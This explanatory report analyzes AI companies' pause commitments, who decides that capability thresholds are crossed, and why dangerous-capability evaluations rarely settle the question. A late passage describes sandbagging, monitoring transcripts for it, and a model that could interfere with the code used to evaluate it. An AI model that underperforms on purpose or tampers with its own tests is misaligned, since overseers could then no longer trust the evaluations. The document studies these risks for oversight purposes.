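# What happens inside an organization when a pause commitment triggers

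## What does a company promise when it commits to pause?

A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay the training or release of an AI model if a stated condition is met. Since 2023, several of the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems of their time, have published such promises. Training is a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can usually train away any restraints its maker built in, so companies treat theft of the weights as a danger in its own right.

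Companies run capability evaluations because nobody can tell what a model can do just by inspecting its weights. These are tests or expert assessments of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as talk an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. If it can, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk, such as refusals, monitoring, isolation and protection of the weights. A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out which abilities worry it, which safeguards each one requires and who decides.

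A company can publish a safety framework without promising to pause. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI safety non-profit METR. Nine had stated conditions for halting a release, and eight had stated conditions for halting development. The four without conditions for halting development were Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

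### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea publicly in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer following the proposal would name the abilities it could not yet handle safely, test for them, and stop improving its models if one gained those abilities before adequate protections were in place. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the design. Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about the danger could all accept the proposal. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would expect a pause soon, while a skeptic would expect the tests to keep finding nothing dangerous and the promise to have little effect. METR acknowledged that this depends on tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and in 2023 nobody could be sure of building such tests. METR also expected that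 voluntary promises would not be enough to contain the risk, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drew on the same ideas, into effect on September 19, a week before METR's post. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

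Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the framing, described the general form a year later in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs the time. In his worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and to keep the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even store it. Karnofsky thought that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before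 the model has the ability.

### Six elements

A company that reaches the "if" in an if-then commitment has several decisions to make, even though the phrase suggests an automatic response. Six elements determine what the company has bound itself to do.

The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for a response. The evidence standard defines what shows that a model has reached that level and whether to treat doubtful cases as having reached it. The decision-maker judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a finding that it has, or may have, is usually the trigger that puts the commitment into force. The required action is what the company must then do. Its exact wording matters because it can allow alternatives to a pause. For example, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Carnegie Endowment quotes, offered to put work on hold "or implement additional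 protocols". The restart condition is what the company must show before halted work may resume. Some commitments also have an escape clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards or proceed under stated conditions, such as when a rival has already gone ahead.

The table fills in the six for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, and for Anthropic's policy from the 2023 original to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The Anthropic column is now historical, because by April 2026 the company had dropped the pause commitment and adopted Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports.

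| Element | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2023: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that a model can copy itself unaided. 2025: named levels for weapons and for automated AI research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Evidence | 2023: tests set to trip early. 2025: a positive case that the model falls short of the threshold | Automated tests, deeper expert studies where wanted, and "holistic judgment" |
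| Decision-maker | 2025: the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| Required action | 2023: pause training. 2025: interim safeguards; no training of equally capable or stronger models without the required security | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: halt further development |
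| Restart condition | 2023: next safety level defined and its containment measures in place. 2025: required security in place and shown to be sufficient | Critical: safeguards and security controls "specified" |
| Escape clause | 2023: extreme emergency. 2025: a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |

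The row on evidence doesn't show a large change in Anthropic's safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation that training would have taken without any improvement in methods). It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again after a fourfold increase, still within the sixfold margin. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be.

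Anthropic moved to a rule-out standard, under which it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could make the case that the model fell far enough short. Doubt about a model's abilities therefore leads to more safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no such general rule, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses the same language, announcing that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra.

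The escape clauses also differ more than the short entries suggest. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that its models could acceptably pose a catastrophic risk because other companies' models might. By 2025 it had accepted a version of that argument. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause is stricter on timing, because the company must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system already exists. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change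 does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### What High and Critical mean at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It rates a capability High if it significantly expands existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical if it creates a new way "with no ready precedent".

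In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is rated Critical if, without human help, it can use tools to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

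In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it uses connected equipment to complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat. For self-improvement, High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

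These descriptions are careful, but people could still disagree about whether a model meets them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, points out that the High level for biology does not specify whether a model must help one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

### Specified or installed

For every Critical capability, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has written down what the safeguards must be, before anyone has built them, switched them on or checked that they work. For example, if OpenAI decided that a Critical hacking model may run only on machines with no internet connection, under a monitor that can stop it, the halt could end before engineers had disconnected any machines.

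Other passages support a stricter reading. OpenAI also wrote that Critical systems need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so presumably a document alone would not be enough to resume. But the framework doesn't describe those safeguards; the examples in its appendix are for High systems. OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026. By then, OpenAI had already said that Astra might have reached that level.

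Anthropic had closed this gap in 2023. If a model came close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had both defined the next safety level and implemented its containment measures. This condition requires engineering work, while OpenAI could satisfy a literal reading of its own condition by writing a memo.

### Training, internal use and release

A "pause" can mean any of three things. A company can withhold a model from release while it continues to train the model and use it in-house. It can restrict internal use, so that its own staff stop giving the model work such as writing code or running experiments. Or it can halt training, so that the model stops gaining ability. A training halt may cover a whole program or a single run of reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model improves by trial, error and scoring. OpenAI halted this stage in 2026.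 Sales can continue during a training halt. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one.

Withholding a model from release keeps it from malicious customers, but it could still be stolen or misbehave inside the company. Anthropic therefore separated deployment risks from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing a powerful model. This separation also meant that, under its 2025 text, Anthropic could continue training once it had met the required security standard, even if the safeguards for release weren't ready.

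Under OpenAI's rules, a model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment. For High self-improvement ability, the specific guideline lists only security controls. This seems backwards, since a model that speeds up AI research is the one staff will most want to use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also tentatively favors stronger rules here.

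At Critical, the instruction to halt "further development" is broader but vaguer, because OpenAI never defined development. The phrase might cover only the model that reached the threshold, or its successors as well, and it is unclear whether staff may keep using the existing model. The 2025 instruction would have been clearer if it had separated research, internal deployment and external deployment, as the headings in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) do.

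### How much the OpenAI text obliges

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that a company promises very little when it commits to pause. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object's design allows its users some actions and prevents others, and which scholars have recently extended to policies. They graded clauses by strength, based on whether a clause allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. They applied this scale to OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories.

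They found that OpenAI prioritizes evaluating some of the risks in three of the 24 categories, and that it requests these evaluations but does not require them. They also found that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, a label OpenAI removed in 2025, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if rivals do. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practices.

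The finding about the chief executive is the strongest, because it rests on plain wording. Leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group, which OpenAI notes has no power to "filibuster". The other findings are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues find that the framework makes no demands, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any voluntary policy, so it can't be used to distinguish a strict policy from a loose one. Dropping the "Medium" label is also weak encouragement. They do not examine the halt instruction at Critical, but their main point applies there too, since an executive who can overrule the advisers on a release can also overrule them on a halt, unless the board steps in.

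*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reaches a similar conclusion ("isn't much of a commitment") for a different reason. OpenAI never stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk is compatible with any level of danger. The two critiques disagree about the escape clause. Coggins and colleagues read it as tolerating dangerous releases once a rival has made one. The commentary supports the clause because OpenAI would have to say publicly that it was lowering its safeguards, and a recognized procedure could make that easier to admit. The commentary's position is probably stronger, since a company under pressure from a rival may well find some way to proceed, and outsiders can see a declared exception more easily than a quiet reinterpretation.

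Neither critique discusses the law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, implement it and comply with it. This can make a voluntary promise legally binding, but only as the company worded it. A company can therefore comply by leaving the decision to its chief executive, or by ending a halt with a specification, if its framework allows that.

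## Who is entitled to say that the threshold has been crossed?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company itself decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Regulators, auditors and outside experts can advise or criticize, but none of them has a vote under the companies' safety frameworks. Within each company, the outcome depends heavily on who can start a review and who can block a decision the chief executive has made.

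The table sets out the formal position. It includes a body not mentioned earlier, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review | Staff, through tests before each deployment; the Safety Advisory Group, by asking for deeper studies | Staff, through risk reports every three to six months; the Trust, by requesting an outside review | Staff, through early warning tests |
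| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can block or reverse | The board | Either of the two, on a natural reading; the board and the Trust in one type of case | A council that withholds approval |
| If they disagree | The chief executive prevails unless the board steps in | No stated rule | No stated rule |

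### OpenAI

OpenAI separates the finding that a model has crossed a threshold from the decision about what to do. Before each deployment, staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study. If the group concludes that the model has crossed it, the group recommends safeguards. OpenAI leaves "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a delegate.

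Read closely, this lets the group decide whether the threshold has been crossed and leaves the chief executive to decide only how to respond. The distinction would matter if an executive wanted to deny that a model was Critical rather than admit it and carry on. But it offers little protection in practice. The chief executive can act without the group, appoints its members and chair, and can reappoint them when their one-year terms end. OpenAI allows reappointment for continuity of experience, which is reasonable, but it means that a member who recommends an expensive halt is advising the person who will soon decide whether that member stays. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and a halt is about the most disruptive recommendation the group could make.

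OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. However, OpenAI does not promise to refer a case to the board when the chief executive rejects the group's advice, or to wait for the directors before acting. The directors would eventually hear about a release because releases are public, but they would hear about a training run only if someone told them.

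It is also unclear who would start a review in the middle of training, when a halt would matter most. OpenAI routinely tests models before deployment, and tests them during development if its own forecasts justify it. The Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to request a deeper study of a model that may be approaching Critical. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But they cannot force anyone to run a test, so whoever schedules the tests has as much influence over a halt as whoever reads the results.

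OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, gives another board an oversight role. The directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. This probably changes little, because for details of who decides on a deployment, the document refers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive.

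Outsiders can't see whether the chain worked as written in the case that mattered most. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, went further and made a positive finding, with the words "we now believe". Neither announcement mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the group and the chief executive disagreed or whether one of them never took part.

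*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team that prepares the evidence. The report dates this to July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must agree, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

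If the chief executive and the officer must both approve, each has a veto, which no member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. But Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree. The model might stay on hold until they agree, or the chief executive might prevail. The officer is a member of staff, so in a long disagreement they would probably give way or be replaced, unless the board intervened.

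The officer also has an unusual number of jobs. The same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem. Staff can complain anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. These rules protect people who report a broken procedure, but they do less for an employee who thinks the two executives followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion.

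The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve a risk report in advance only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes the approval requirement as extra oversight for special cases.

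A veto is sensible here because a company under pressure from rivals would find this argument especially tempting. But the executives who need the approval also approve the report that makes the argument. If they instead approve a report concluding that Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, they can go ahead without the directors or the trustees. An honest executive could easily believe either version when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research already required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

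The Trust has gained some power since then. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when choosing outside reviewers. Since April, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice, and the Trust can also request an outside review on its own initiative. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR, for example, reviewed a risk report from August 2026. Reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot stop it, and their comments may arrive after the decision.

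Other changes have gone the opposite way. In February Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticize each draft. By July it promised only "comprehensive internal feedback", without saying that the critics would be separate from the authors. It had also guaranteed all staff with regular clearance access to the complete report, but reduced this to at least 200 employees because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred informed employees are still a considerable check. They have no formal power, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff who act together can have more influence than those who hold it.

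### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relies on early warning tests, with "alert thresholds" that the company sets to be crossed before a model reaches a dangerous level. After an alert, staff draw up a response plan for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a dangerous level, the appropriate body must also find the case for its safety adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

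The framework lists the three councils with "and/or", so it is unclear whether a plan needs approval from all three, which would give each a veto, or from only one. The framework has no rule for a split between them, or for a case in which they want a halt and Google's executives do not. The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to the parent company, so people outside the laboratory may have a say too. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have made the laboratory more independent of Google, but Google ended the talks without agreeing to one, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. If the councils and the parent company disagreed about a halt today, ordinary corporate authority would presumably settle it.

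Committees have an advantage over a single decision-maker because several people would have to give way before an unsafe plan went through, but no one in particular is responsible for the decision. If OpenAI proceeds with a model it should have halted, the public knows that the chief executive made the decision or chose the person who did. If Google DeepMind did the same, the public would first have to find out which council had met.

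### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have the formal authority to overrule the chief executive, and their strongest power over that office is dismissal. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a month before the company published its first safety framework, so the dismissal was not a decision about whether a threshold had been crossed. The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. The dismissal tested the board's authority over the chief executive, on which a pause commitment at OpenAI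 ultimately rests.

The directors were in a strong legal position. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, so shareholders could not vote them out. Four of the six supported the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

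The board backed down because it needed other people's cooperation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned on the first day. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

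A board with the formal authority to order a halt would still depend on engineers to stop the training run and keep it stopped. If enough of them disagreed, they could refuse, or a partner with its own computers could offer them somewhere else to continue.

A board could fare better in a dispute over a threshold than OpenAI's did in 2023. The directors gave staff almost no explanation then, which left them with few defenders when the employees' letter began to circulate. Directors enforcing a pause commitment could point to a published rule and a set of test results, and they could order the halt without dismissing anyone. Some of the employees who signed the 2023 letter might well have supported a halt on those terms. Two of the 2023 directors, Toner and McCauley, were more pessimistic, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.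 One fight over a chief executive's candor is limited evidence for such a general claim, although it does show how quickly money and loyalty can outweigh a legal right.

The episode also showed how much the directors depended on the chief executive for information. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new products. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, he told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Directors can hardly reverse a decision about a threshold if they rely on the person who made it to tell them what the reviewers said.

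### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft also had a threshold that someone had to declare. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license covered only the technology that came before AGI. Reaching AGI did not require any work to stop, but the clause raised the same difficulty as a pause commitment, because one party could make a declaration with large consequences under a definition that left plenty of room for argument.

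OpenAI's incentives were the reverse of those in a safety framework, where a company that declares a dangerous capability takes on burdens and so has a reason to wait. Declaring AGI would have benefited OpenAI by freeing its most valuable technology from Microsoft's license, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to want a say in the decision.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to narrow the board's discretion. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check such a figure, though it measures commercial success better than intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential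 research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The arrangement lasted about six months. On February 27, 2026, the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On April 27, they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the clause was gone.

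After that, people could speak about AGI more freely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's slogan for its September release. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president again, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier, the declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

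The history of the clause suggests why safety frameworks lack such a panel. Microsoft had money to lose from a false declaration and enough bargaining power to insist on verification. If a company wrongly decides that its model is below a capability threshold, the people at risk are mostly members of the public, who have no contract with the company and had no part in writing its rules. Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem by giving independent committees access to a trial's results while it is still running. AI companies could give outside experts the same access, but they would lose control of their own schedules if a panel had power over a halt, and they have no counterparty to demand such a panel.

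### Can an outsider declare a breach?

So far, companies have been the main judges of whether they broke their own rules. Anthropic has sometimes reported its own lapses, as in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Anthropic now also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The firm could report that a required approval was missing, but its mandate does not include judging whether the executives' decision was right.

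In February 2026, OpenAI faced a more serious accusation, this time from outside the company. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that the company's own framework required. A misaligned model pursues harmful actions of its own instead of following its user's or developer's wishes.

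The dispute concerned one row of a table. For a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI lists several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". That entry has no further condition, but in the neighboring column, which explains the danger, OpenAI warns about models that could get around its monitoring and isolation "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

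OpenAI read the two columns together to mean that the safeguards are necessary only if a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy, and concluded that the requirement did not apply. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but maintained that it had complied with the law.

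This reading has some merit. A model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause a disaster on its own initiative, so a rule against that danger is less necessary. The complaint also has a gap, because the disputed entry concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, not release to customers. That gap may be small, since OpenAI said at the launch that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. That statement does not show how widely they used it, however.

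The framework's wording nevertheless supports The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's appendix on misalignment lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a company can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Claiming that a model cannot act alone is therefore a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have to support the claim with evidence in a safeguards report. If a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied, there would be little reason to list it there. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report whenever a model reaches High in any category.

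OpenAI might have satisfied its own rule by writing that report. Skipping the report may have made little practical difference if the judgment about autonomy was correct. For a pause commitment, it matters more that the company decided what the rule meant after the model had reached the threshold, and that the group responsible for overseeing the framework also helped make the finding that took the model outside it.

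An outsider who disagrees can publish a complaint, as The Midas Project did, or take it to California's attorney general, who alone can sue under the state's law. The second option now looks more limited for a complaint about a halt. OpenAI has since designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document it must follow under the California law. The framework repeats the definition of Critical hacking ability almost word for word, under the name Tier 3, but leaves out the instruction to halt further development. Instead, a general rule lets OpenAI approve continued development if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

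## Why does the evidence so rarely settle the question?

OpenAI used indirect tests to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone for long periods, and companies judge most capability thresholds the same way. A threshold describes something a person or a model could do in the outside world, such as make a weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so companies give the model safer tasks that resemble parts of it. If a weak model fails these tasks, that is fairly convincing evidence that it is below the threshold. The results become much harder to interpret as models approach the threshold, which is when a company needs to know whether its pause commitment applies.

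### From a sentence to a score

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is typical. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. To turn this into a test, staff and outside specialists first decide which attackers and weapons to worry about, and which steps most attackers would fail at. They then write tasks that resemble those steps and choose a score that counts as worrying.

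Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes two long virology tasks that three outside organizations helped to develop. Anthropic takes a score below 50% as evidence that a model does not need the company's third tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and a score above 80% as evidence that it does. Scores in between call for more study. Opus 4.6's best scores in five attempts were 79% on one task and 90% on the other. Two older models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had scored 85% and 89% on the first task, although Opus 4.6 did better than either across Anthropic's biology tests as a whole. A difference of a few points around a cutoff probably means very little.

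Anthropic also changes its cutoffs. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, some of them with Claude's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the cutoff to 1.8, saying this better reflects the difficulty of carrying out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. The change did not affect the conclusion, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. But if a later group averages three, Anthropic will treat the result as reassuring, even though it would have been a warning under the old cutoff.

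The trial is also a poor guide to progress between models. Groups given two days with Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures, those given three days with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those given four days with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Failures fell as the time allowed rose, so the ranking may reflect the time limits more than the models. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the gap.

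### How tests stop being informative

A test saturates when models score so well on it that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology exam where experts average 22%, and it was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower cutoff on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Such results prove little about danger because, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains, the knowledge in multiple-choice tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" to cause severe harm. Although a model that fails these tests is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, the advice of one that passes may still not work in the laboratory.

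Anthropic had the same trouble testing for hacking and AI research skills. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and passed the cutoffs on most of the tasks that involve improving machine-learning code. Anthropic said it would discontinue those tasks because it could no longer use them to rule anything out.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's full ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding better ways to use models. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of code, the best result with the company's standard scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions) was a 190-fold speedup. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold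 speedup, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model's result fell short of a week's skilled work or exceeded it.

Companies try to keep their tests from underestimating what a model can do. Anthropic tests versions of the model without safety training, which are less likely to refuse, and counts the highest score any version achieves. OpenAI also tests versions that rarely refuse. These precautions make any underestimate smaller, but a company still cannot know what scaffold somebody will build next year.

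The obvious remedy is to watch people do real laboratory work, but this is slow. When Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, it had preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on physical tasks from a biological threat scenario. This is probably the most relevant kind of evidence available, but the Gemini model used in the trial was 2.5 Pro, the predecessor of the model under review.

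Faster human trials have to be smaller or leave out laboratory work. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours each to plan novel biological work. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. The trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, but with so few participants it could have missed any difference that was not large.

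A model may also behave differently because it is under test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when the difference is large enough to make the test invalid. Its framework calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and its earlier versions. Another Claude model searched the transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted work, and a researcher read the suspicious ones. This would probably catch a clumsy attempt, but it would be less likely to catch a model that underperformed without leaving traces in its written reasoning. A grader from the same family of models might also share the tested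 model's blind spots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has since given evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance their own section in its assessment of weapons risks.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6 and to analyze the results. A model with harmful aims could in principle have interfered. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and did not consider the risk significant, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

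### The zone of ambiguity

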